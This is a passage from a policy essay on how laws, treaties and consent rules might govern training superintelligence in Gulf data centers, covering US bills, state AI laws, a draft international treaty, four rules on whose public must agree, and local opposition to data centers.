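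It is less clear whether the ban would apply to an American company's operations in Abu Dhabi. Neither the sponsors nor the press seems to have discussed foreign subsidiaries. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and one of the leading cases arose in Saudi Arabia. Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, worked in Dhahran for the Arabian American Oil Company, then a Delaware corporation, and sued it for discrimination after it fired him. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law against job discrimination did not protect him there. Congress changed that law the same year to cover Americans working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies that an American employer controls.

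Congress could do the same for superintelligence by adapting the wording of the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a bill that would prohibit "United States persons" from advancing AI inside China. A version that applied worldwide would cover OpenAI's employees in Abu Dhabi.

Even without such a clause, the Sanders and Casar bill would probably apply to most of what OpenAI is likely to do there, because courts also consider where the conduct that a law targets takes place. If engineers in San Francisco wrote the code, started a run in Abu Dhabi over a network and copied the weights home, OpenAI would be developing and possessing the model in California. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a foreign subsidiary that has its own engineers and keeps the weights abroad. The bill also bans funding, so the parent company could not pay for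 the subsidiary's work from the United States, but Emirati funding might avoid that ban. If American investors bought G42, it would be equally unclear whether the bill covered anything G42 did entirely in the UAE.

### How the American pause would end

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The chips approved for G42 in November 2025 could perform that many operations in a little over three days. The UAE's K2 Horizon models fall below the threshold.

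The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

Public support plays no part in any of these steps. The bill's sponsors said that Americans and people throughout the world should determine the future of AI, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But officials of the new department would be the ones to end the pause, and they could do so even if most Americans objected. The ban on superintelligence itself has no expiry, which makes it formally stricter than the Statement, but Congress could repeal it with an ordinary vote,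 without scientific consensus or "strong" public support.

Another Sanders bill comes closer to meeting the public-support condition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The moratorium would continue until such a law "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Elected representatives would therefore have to openly permit construction to resume, which is roughly the authorization the Statement requires, though only Americans would give it.

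On its own, a moratorium on building data centers in the United States would benefit Abu Dhabi, since companies that could not build there would look abroad. The bill would therefore also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers and protect people from AI's existential risks. Neither Gulf state would easily meet that requirement now, given their rules on unions and lack of any law on extreme risks from AI. The export restriction's effect would depend on who judged foreign laws, and how strictly.

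Neither bill is close to passing. Cappelletti gave the ban "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, and both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a law could matter more in the Gulf than its narrow scope suggests, because research on recursive self-improvement relies on inference, and the Abu Dhabi campus is advertised for inference.

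*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on a similar campaign in Britain. One supporter warned of superintelligence "developed within the UK's borders", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A law that covered only development in Britain would not stop a British company from training a model in Abu Dhabi. But a similar UAE law would apply to everyone who used the campus, including OpenAI.

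### State laws on frontier models

The American laws already in force are state laws, and they are much milder. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

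The definition does not mention where training takes place. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so it could not escape the law by using chips in Abu Dhabi. For a developer based elsewhere, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is a helpful precedent. The Supreme Court upheld California's rule that pork sold in the state must come from pigs whose mothers had enough room to turn around, although nearly all of those pigs live in other states. California can probably impose similar rules on a model sold there, though courts might be more cautious about conduct in a foreign country.

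New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law requires some connection to New York, such as building, offering or running the model there. It would cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold to a bank in Manhattan. It would not cover a model that a developer trained abroad and used only in its own California offices, although SB 53 still would.

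Both laws reach frontier developers fairly well but almost no one else. Oracle does not become a frontier developer by running a data center for OpenAI, nor does Nvidia by selling the chips. Neither law covers the Emirati university behind K2 Horizon, because its models are too small. OpenAI's own duties can also be narrow. If someone stole model weights from a data center in the Gulf, SB 53 would count the theft itself as a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury.

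Neither law gives a state the power to refuse a training run, and neither provides for consulting the public. Both do make some information public. A resident of Abu Dhabi can read OpenAI's published framework as easily as a Californian can, and it may tell her more about the risks of the technology than her own government has. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but it exempts those summaries from public records requests.

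### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

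Despite its title, the accord on "Super Intelligence" is about AI in general. Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and an executive order signed on the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use the new term for all AI. The reported commitments do not stop anyone from building AI that outperforms all humans.

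An auditor hired under the accord could examine training in the Gulf, since a company's internal controls should cover its work wherever the chips are. The six companies include the main user of Stargate UAE, the cluster's chip supplier, and a customer of Humain. They do not include Oracle, which is to help run the cluster, or G42, which is building it. The reported terms do not require an auditor to tell residents of the host country anything.

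Less than a week before the signing, Casar dismissed voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a little unfair, because a company that advertises a promise and breaks it can face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission. But companies usually get out of a voluntary promise by withdrawing it, and one that did so openly would probably be safe from such a case.

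### Suppliers, operators and investors

Export licenses make Nvidia the easiest company for the US government to control, although Nvidia no longer needs them to supply the main buyers in the UAE. The government could in principle require evidence of public support as a condition of a license, but officials would then have to decide what evidence to accept from a country where criticism is dangerous.

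Operators are subject to the law where they work, so Oracle must obey Emirati law in Abu Dhabi as well as American law at home. Contracts may be a more practical way to limit what operators do. Microsoft's agreement with G42 gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and a landlord, lender or customer could ask for a similar right to check the size of training runs. Such a clause would bind only the companies that signed it, and they could agree to drop it without telling anyone.

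A further difficulty is that the investors are state funds. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review some minority stakes in sensitive technology companies, and the president can block a deal. The committee looks for national security risks from the investor's influence over the company, not from what the company plans to build. A criminal ban on funding, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would go further, but a foreign state's company might claim immunity. In *Türkiye Halk Bankasi v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the main statute on foreign states' immunity does not protect a state-owned bank from criminal prosecution, but it left open whether common-law rules might. Even if the courts allowed it, prosecuting a fund chaired by an ally's national security adviser would also be a diplomatic decision.

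### What the host states' own rules cover

Either host state could ban large training runs immediately, because each has full authority over the data centers on its soil and neither ruler has to win a vote. But neither state appears to have a general AI law, and their existing rules mostly concern personal data and good conduct.

The UAE has had a federal data protection law since 2021. In 2024 the government added a charter on the development and use of AI, with twelve principles that include safety, transparency and human oversight. The charter is not binding and sets no limit on how large or capable a model may be. Saudi Arabia also has a data protection law, and its data and AI authority has published voluntary ethical principles and guidelines on generative AI. A developer that handled people's data properly could train a superintelligence while following all of these rules.

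Saudi Arabia has considered letting foreign law into some of its data centers. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create three kinds of hub:

| Type of hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and systems | That government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended | A company that operates the site with a foreign government's backing | That government's, under a similar agreement |
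| Virtual | Customers of a cloud company | For the customers' content, the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has approved |

Lawyers often call the first kind a data embassy. It is meant to reassure foreign customers that Saudi officials will not read their files. The UAE already has something comparable in Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone whose courts apply English common law, although federal criminal law still applies there.

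The draft could help enforce limits on superintelligence, though that isn't its purpose. If OpenAI trained a model in a virtual hub under American law, an American court might order it to stop, and the draft provides for Saudi authorities to help carry out such orders. A rule backed by American voters could then take effect inside the kingdom, but only if American law banned the training. Saudi Arabia could also sign the same kind of agreement with China or any other government, and the rules in that hub would reflect a public decision only if that country's public had made one.

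The Saudi government took comments on the draft until May 14, 2025 through Istitlaa, its website for public consultation on proposed laws. This is a rare case of the state asking the public about hosting foreign data centers, but the questions were about jurisdiction and data, and most of those able to answer them were probably lawyers and cloud companies. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law in the year and a half since.

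### A treaty that would bind the hosts

American law can bind American companies abroad only to a limited extent, and a host state could invite developers from other countries or train models itself. A treaty could cover these cases. Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. A council led by the United States and China would oversee the treaty, and a technical body would monitor compliance.

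The draft does not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP. It requires developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand and accept monitoring, and it bans larger runs. The limits are ten times lower for further training of an existing model.

The proposal also calls for monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which would have cost about half a million dollars in 2025. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, a cluster of exactly 16 performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small company or university could keep one without posing much of a threat. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will have almost 16,000 times as much computing power.

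If the UAE joined, it would have to declare every cluster above that size, including any its armed forces used, and keep the chips at sites where monitors could check them. It would also have to accept inspections when other members suspected cheating. OpenAI could still serve existing versions of ChatGPT from Abu Dhabi, since the draft allows people to keep using current models, but it could not train a successor there.

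The draft would also restrict the UAE's own program. The main training runs for the two largest K2 Horizon models would have been illegal. Abu Dhabi could still adapt the largest model to Arabic. Each token of further training takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so it could use about 700 billion tokens before reaching the lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. The draft also bans research that would make AI training much more efficient, which would limit what the university could study and publish.

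Some of these duties conflict with the secrecy that followed the Iranian attacks, and with the plans made since then to disperse the data centers and put some of them underground. The treaty would work better with fewer, larger sites that monitors can easily reach. A host could give inspectors the locations in confidence, but each additional bunker would make it harder to show that the list was complete.

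If either Gulf state refused to join, it would first lose its supply of new AI chips, because members may not export them to non-members and neither state makes advanced chips. It could keep running the chips it already had for some years. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow members to respond with sanctions or sabotage and, as a last resort, to destroy the hardware. A country that has already had drones hit its data centers would presumably take that threat seriously.

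This is the most objectionable part of the plan, because it allows members to use force against a state for breaking a rule it never accepted. Scher and colleagues regard superintelligence built anywhere as a danger to everyone, which is also the best reason to think a host state's permission is not enough. However, two governments would make most of the decisions under the plan, and one of them, like the host states, does not hold competitive national elections.

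The public would have a say, if at all, only when their country joined the treaty. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. In the UAE, the rulers would ratify it in the Supreme Council, and the government would then have to inform the Federal National Council. The Saudi Shura Council would study the text, but the king would decide. After a country joined, public opinion there could neither lift nor prolong the halt, because its end depends only on safety.

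Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct American officials to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders has urged Trump to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a ban. Trump has rejected international control of AI and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

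| Actor | Instruments | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | SB 53 and the RAISE Act; the White House accord; the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, if passed | Present laws require disclosure and cannot stop a run; the ban's application to work done wholly abroad is uncertain |
| Chip supplier, such as Nvidia | US export licenses; chip restrictions in the data center moratorium bill, if passed | The main buyers in the UAE no longer need licenses; no published condition concerns the public |
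| Operator, such as Oracle or Humain | Host-state law; contracts; for American operators, US law | State AI laws cover those who train models, not those who run data centers; the parties can change a contract privately |
| Sovereign investor, such as MGX | US review of foreign investment; the proposed ban on funding | The review concerns national security; a state fund may claim immunity from prosecution |
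| Host state, the UAE or Saudi Arabia | Its own laws; the draft treaty, if adopted | Neither state limits large training runs; the treaty has no members and does not require public support |

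## Four ways to apply the condition to a monarchy that hosts foreign compute

Anyone who wrote the public-support condition into a law or treaty would have to decide whose support it required. When an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi, the drafters could look to Americans, to the people who live in the UAE, or to both. They could also take a government's word for what its public thinks or insist on hearing from the public itself. Four rules are worth comparing:

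- Rule A, self-certification: each state declares, by its own procedures, that its public supports the work done on its territory.
- Rule B, host agreement: the host state's residents must freely agree, or nobody may do the work there.
- Rule C, home agreement: the public of the developer's home state must agree, wherever the chips are.
- Rule D, double agreement: the home public and the host state's residents must both agree.

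"The work" here means developing superintelligence, so none of these rules would stop anyone in Dubai from using ChatGPT. People agree freely if they are informed, can refuse safely, and their refusal would have a real effect.

### The rules in four cases

| Case | A: self-certification | B: host agreement | C: home agreement | D: double agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US company trains in Abu Dhabi against US opinion | Allowed once the UAE government certifies | Barred unless UAE residents freely agree | Barred | Barred |
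| The US public agrees, but nobody has asked people in the UAE | Allowed once the UAE government certifies | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| A Gulf state company trains its own system | Allowed once its government certifies | Barred unless residents freely agree | Same as B | Same as B |
| A company barred at home moves its training to Riyadh | Allowed once the Saudi government certifies | Barred unless Saudi residents freely agree | Barred, unless the company can change its home | Barred; if the company changes its home, same as B |

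The case closest to the present is a US company training a superintelligence despite opposition from the US public. In its announcement of Stargate UAE, OpenAI described the wider Stargate program as building compute "in service of safe, secure, and broadly beneficial AGI". Only 16 percent of Americans in Bryson Gillette's poll wanted companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions. If OpenAI tried to train a superintelligence in Abu Dhabi now, only self-certification would allow it. Host agreement could allow it later if UAE residents freely agreed, even if most Americans were still opposed.

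When a Gulf company trains its own system, its home country is also the host, so rules B, C and D all require the same public's agreement. But under the July 2026 export rule, G42 is supposed to become a US company by April 2027. Requiring home agreement would then move the decision from Emiratis to Americans, even though the buildings, the chips and possibly the chairman would stay the same.

### Whether a government can answer for its public

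Self-certification would be the easiest rule for governments to accept. States already ratify treaties this way, each following its own constitution without asking how the others chose their legislators. The rule also avoids letting foreigners decide what Emiratis think, a power the United States or China could easily abuse. And it treats the monarchies no worse than the United States, which has never held a vote on superintelligence either.

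Self-certification lets a ruler declare public support on his people's behalf, and in the Gulf he would often be doing so for his own investment. The Saudi crown prince, for example, would certify public support for the plans of Humain, which he chairs. Under this rule, all four projects in the table can go ahead as soon as the host government wants them to, so the condition adds little more than paperwork. Drafters could require evidence with the certificate, such as a survey by an independent university. Requiring more evidence would bring self-certification closer to host agreement.

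Host agreement takes the decision away from the ruler and applies equally to American, Chinese and local developers. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved a small version of it on November 3, 2026. Their measure requires a public vote on any development using more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The first two buildings of Stargate UAE are meant to draw ten times the measure's power threshold, and the full campus would draw 250 times the threshold. A vote like Grove City's settles only the use of a site, but it shows that asking residents about a data center is practical where they can answer freely.

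The problem with requiring host agreement is that some peoples could never give it. Saudis cannot safely refuse one of the crown prince's projects and have no lawful way to change the rules on criticism, so the requirement would exclude them for as long as their rulers chose. Finns could host the most important technology of the century and gain any money and influence it brought, while Saudis would be denied the same opportunity because of their government's conduct.

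A defender of the rule can answer that leaving something unbuilt needs no consent. A doctor in Riyadh has never agreed to live without superintelligence, but nobody wrongs her by not building it, whereas building it could expose her to a danger she never accepted. This seems right for superintelligence, but it would be a much weaker defense of a ban on ordinary data centers, which residents may well want for the services and jobs. It also leaves a problem of enforcement, because stopping the Saudi government from building takes pressure or force, and whoever applies it claims an authority over Saudis that Saudis did not grant.

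The Saudi government could end the exclusion by letting people discuss a project and answer a survey about it without fear. If it badly wanted the business, it would have a reason to do so, but it would be easier to hire a pollster more willing to report the result it wants.

### When the developer moves

Home agreement fits how companies build AI, because the developer decides what a model becomes and its home state can punish the developer wherever the chips are. A company that failed to persuade Americans would gain nothing by moving its training runs to Abu Dhabi.

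However, the rule gives no say to people who live around the data center. If Americans agreed and nobody asked anyone in the UAE, American voters would be accepting a risk on behalf of builders who work near an air base that Iran has attacked. Supporters of the rule could reply that local planning law should decide where data centers go, but in the Gulf that would return the decision to the rulers.

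A company could also try to escape a prohibition by changing its "home". Suppose the United States bars an American developer from going further, and the developer rents chips in Riyadh. Moving only the training run would not help, because the developer would still be American. But it could set up a Saudi company, transfer the model weights to it and persuade its researchers to follow. If home means the place of incorporation, the relevant public would then be the Saudi one. Drafters could prevent this by fixing each developer's home as of the day the ban began, or by basing it on where the developer's owners, senior staff and earlier models came from.

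Such a move would be difficult but possible. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for Humain could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the run might be over before a slow home state noticed. Humain would need American licenses for more chips, and Washington could refuse to grant them. The UAE would make a better refuge, because for now its government and G42 can import chips without a license, and they would keep any they had already imported if the rules changed. The researchers might be the hardest to move, since they could easily find other jobs and many would not want to live within range of Iranian missiles.

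### Adding a second veto

Double agreement handles relocation better. A company that became Saudi would no longer need Americans' permission, but it would still need the free agreement of Saudi residents, which it could not get at present. The rule also gives each public a decision that concerns it directly, with the home public deciding on what its company builds and the host's residents on what happens near them.

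The drawback of requiring both publics to agree is that each gets a veto. If each had an independent, even chance of agreeing, both would agree only a quarter of the time. There is also no obvious reason to stop at two. SoftBank, a partner in Stargate UAE, is Japanese, and the cluster is meant to serve people in dozens of countries. With five publics, the chance that all would agree falls to about 3 percent. Opinions in different countries are probably not independent, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but adding publics still makes agreement less likely.

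A host's veto is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, though, because the developer can go elsewhere. If UAE residents refused, OpenAI could train the same model in Texas, where it would need only Americans to agree. Double agreement is therefore less of an obstacle to developers, and less of a protection for people in the UAE, than it seems. Residents could keep the training out of Abu Dhabi, but a superintelligence trained in Texas would affect them just as much.

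### OpenAI's democratic terms

The companies do not claim to have asked anyone in the Gulf for permission. OpenAI justifies its work there by saying that it is spreading AI on democratic terms. When it launched its program for foreign governments on May 7, 2025, OpenAI (2025) defined "democratic AI" as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". Its examples were letting people choose how they use AI, preventing governments from using it "to amass control", and ensuring free competition. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). The UAE became the program's first partner two weeks after the launch.

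The company can make a fair case for its first example. If everyone in the UAE has ChatGPT, they have a useful tool and some choice about how to use it.

Preventing governments from using AI to amass control is much harder when the main local partner, G42, belongs to the national security adviser's business empire. According to a Wired investigation recounted by CSIS, the Emirati government and a firm called DarkMatter covertly hacked and surveilled journalists and activists for years. After a scandal in 2019, large parts of DarkMatter reportedly went to G42. OpenAI could refuse to allow such uses of its models, and its role in operating the cluster should help it detect them. But its announcement of Stargate UAE included no terms that would bind the Emirati government not to use AI to amass control.

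Free competition is also an awkward fit for a market in which the ruling family controls the main AI company.

More importantly, all three examples are about the use and sale of AI, and a company could honor all of them without asking whether the public wanted superintelligence. OpenAI did write in the same announcement that it was important "to respect democratic processes" and that it was excited about "global democratic input to shape AI", but it left the form of that input to be decided later.

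In practice, the US government supplies the democratic part of the arrangement. OpenAI wrote that working closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI, and its later document on security mentioned contact with the agencies that oversee export controls. This resembles home agreement, with an elected government acting for its public. Sherwood News found it problematic that the US government would in effect approve another country's "sovereign" AI project. It also remarked on the offer of "democratic rails" even though Saudi Arabia and the UAE are monarchies with a history of human rights violations. Lehane used the same phrase to defend the Abu Dhabi project, according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*.

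A better defense would be that people in the UAE are safer with American models under American supervision than with models designed for an autocratic government. That may well be true, but people can benefit from a project without having agreed to it.

### The argument that China would step in

OpenAI also appeals to rivalry with China. In a June 2025 policy paper, it described the Chinese government as promoting an "autocratic version of AI" and determined to lead the world by 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). Applied to the Gulf, the argument is that China will supply the region if the United States does not.

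CSIS set out a careful version of this argument in early 2025. It classed the UAE among the "swing states" that side with neither the United States nor China. It argued that Washington could draw these states away from Chinese technology, and obtain promises on security and responsible use, by attaching conditions to chip sales. G42's conduct gave the theory some support. One of its representatives told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value.

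American chips have not kept Chinese companies out of the region. Other Emirati companies did not follow G42 when it cut its Chinese ties, and three months later, in February 2024, the state telecommunications company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei. China did not publicly complain about the removal of its equipment, which CSIS thought could point to a quiet understanding between the Chinese and Emirati governments. In September 2026, when Nvidia was already supplying Humain, Saudi Arabia turned to China's MiniMax for an Arabic model.

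The threat was weaker than it sounded in 2025, since CSIS judged that China could not yet match the American package of chips, models and cloud services at scale. If Washington had refused, Abu Dhabi would probably have had to accept a smaller or slower campus. Chinese suppliers may have since become a more serious alternative. But the United States has also given up much of what its sales were supposed to secure. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the July 2026 rule and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

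Even if China would otherwise supply the Gulf, that is a reason to waive the public-support condition, not evidence that anyone has met it. The argument does reveal a gap in home agreement, however. If a Chinese company trained a model in Riyadh, home agreement would require the support of the Chinese public, which is no more able to refuse than the Saudi public is. Host agreement would bar both American and Chinese developers if someone could get the Saudi government to enforce it.

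President Trump has also cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers at home. On November 20, 2026, he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build them abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them". According to Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026), he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials, and the only project he mentioned was in Finland. He may not act on the threat, but MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) counted it as a new risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Because fear of China can justify both building in the Gulf and taxing companies for doing so, it is not much help in deciding where the chips should go.

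### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told his staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder compared it with his earlier view that democracies need control over the way powerful AI arrives, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries.

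His reason was money. According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, he put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and connected it with staying at the frontier. Futurism called this a major reversal by a company that had presented itself as the ethical choice and had turned down Saudi money the year before on national security grounds.

The charge of inconsistency is fair, but according to WIRED's report on the memo, Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because he thought it dangerous for authoritarian governments to control the hardware. He wanted Gulf investment without giving those governments that control. He also admitted that the hope of further investment could give the investors some influence. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, later helped lead a financing round for Anthropic in February 2026.

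None of the four rules would apply to that money, because they depend on where the work takes place and where the developer is based. A state whose residents never agreed to superintelligence could still pay for its development in Texas. Amodei's defense is that a company that refuses the money will fall behind those that accept it. He is probably right about any one company acting alone, which is also a good reason for a funding rule that would bind all of them.

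### American communities that refuse

While the Gulf projects went ahead without anyone asking residents, Americans were using their right to oppose local projects. *Q1 2026* (2026), from the research project Data Center Watch, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That roughly matched the whole of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

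A narrower count by the firm Relae, reported in McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*, covers only cancellations. Community opposition led to the cancellation of 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter, compared with seven projects a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 through denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Voters have been even less welcoming. Bonatesta reports that on November 3 they sided with limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. Measures usually reach the ballot only where people already care about the issue, so these places are not a random sample, but national polls also show opposition. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent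 of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months.

Some communities now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because it was worried about its water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring city across the state line. Most local disputes are about water, electricity, noise and land, and few people voting on a zoning rule have superintelligence in mind. These results are therefore good evidence of what happens when residents can refuse a site, but much weaker evidence of what they think of the technology.

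This opposition has not stopped the industry. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, reported more than 300 local moratoriums, but also an estimate that American companies could add over 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, nearly half of it already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's pause on environmental permits had delayed almost 1 gigawatt, about as much as all of Stargate UAE but only 2 percent of what the industry expected to add that year.

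### Whether companies gain by going where nobody can refuse

Several observers expect the refusals to push data centers abroad. AGSI says American AI companies are struggling to secure "popular consent" at home and are exploring other countries, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for the business. Two days after the November votes, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan asked in a headline whether AI investment would look for new destinations. The Gulf also has rivals, and Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects companies to look to Latin America.

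The timing shows that the backlash did not create Stargate UAE. The partners announced it in May 2025, and American local governments passed only 8 moratoriums that June, compared with 173 in June 2026, according to the data in Davis and Olson's article. Companies had other reasons to build in the Gulf. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* cites slow permits and crowded electricity grids in the United States and cheap, abundant energy in the Gulf. Slow permits result partly from giving residents a chance to object, so the wish to avoid delays is hard to separate completely from the wish to avoid opposition.

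A rough calculation suggests that avoiding refusals is worth less than it might seem. Davis and Olson's map shows 539 planned American data centers not yet under construction. If 16 of these were canceled each quarter, a planned project would have about a one in eight chance of being canceled within a year, though the two counts come from different sources and may not cover the same projects. Most of these refusals also come before construction, when the developer has spent money on land and lawyers but has not installed any chips.

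In the Gulf, the danger comes after the chips are installed. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July 2026, after a ceasefire collapsed. Just Security's contributors modeled the war's effect using assumptions they considered conservative: a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs excluding the computers, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Insuring all of Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates will cost $37.9 billion, would cost about $190 million a year at that rate.

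For most companies, residents' inability to refuse data centers is probably a modest advantage at present, and the war outweighs it. A lasting peace in the Gulf or a national moratorium in the United States could change that. A company facing a ban on superintelligence would have a far stronger reason to move abroad than one that had lost a zoning vote, because it could not simply move to another American county.

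Companies can also end up with a silent public without looking for one. If a developer tries many places and builds wherever nobody stops it, its data centers will gradually collect in places where people cannot object. Anyone who then treated a lack of protest as public support would find plenty of it because of how the developer chose its sites.

The same concern about China can lead a company to seek agreement at home. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) argues that American politicians and technology companies must win public support for AI infrastructure for the country to keep its lead. They would have to persuade people who can refuse, and whose opposition led to the cancellation of 16 projects in a single quarter.
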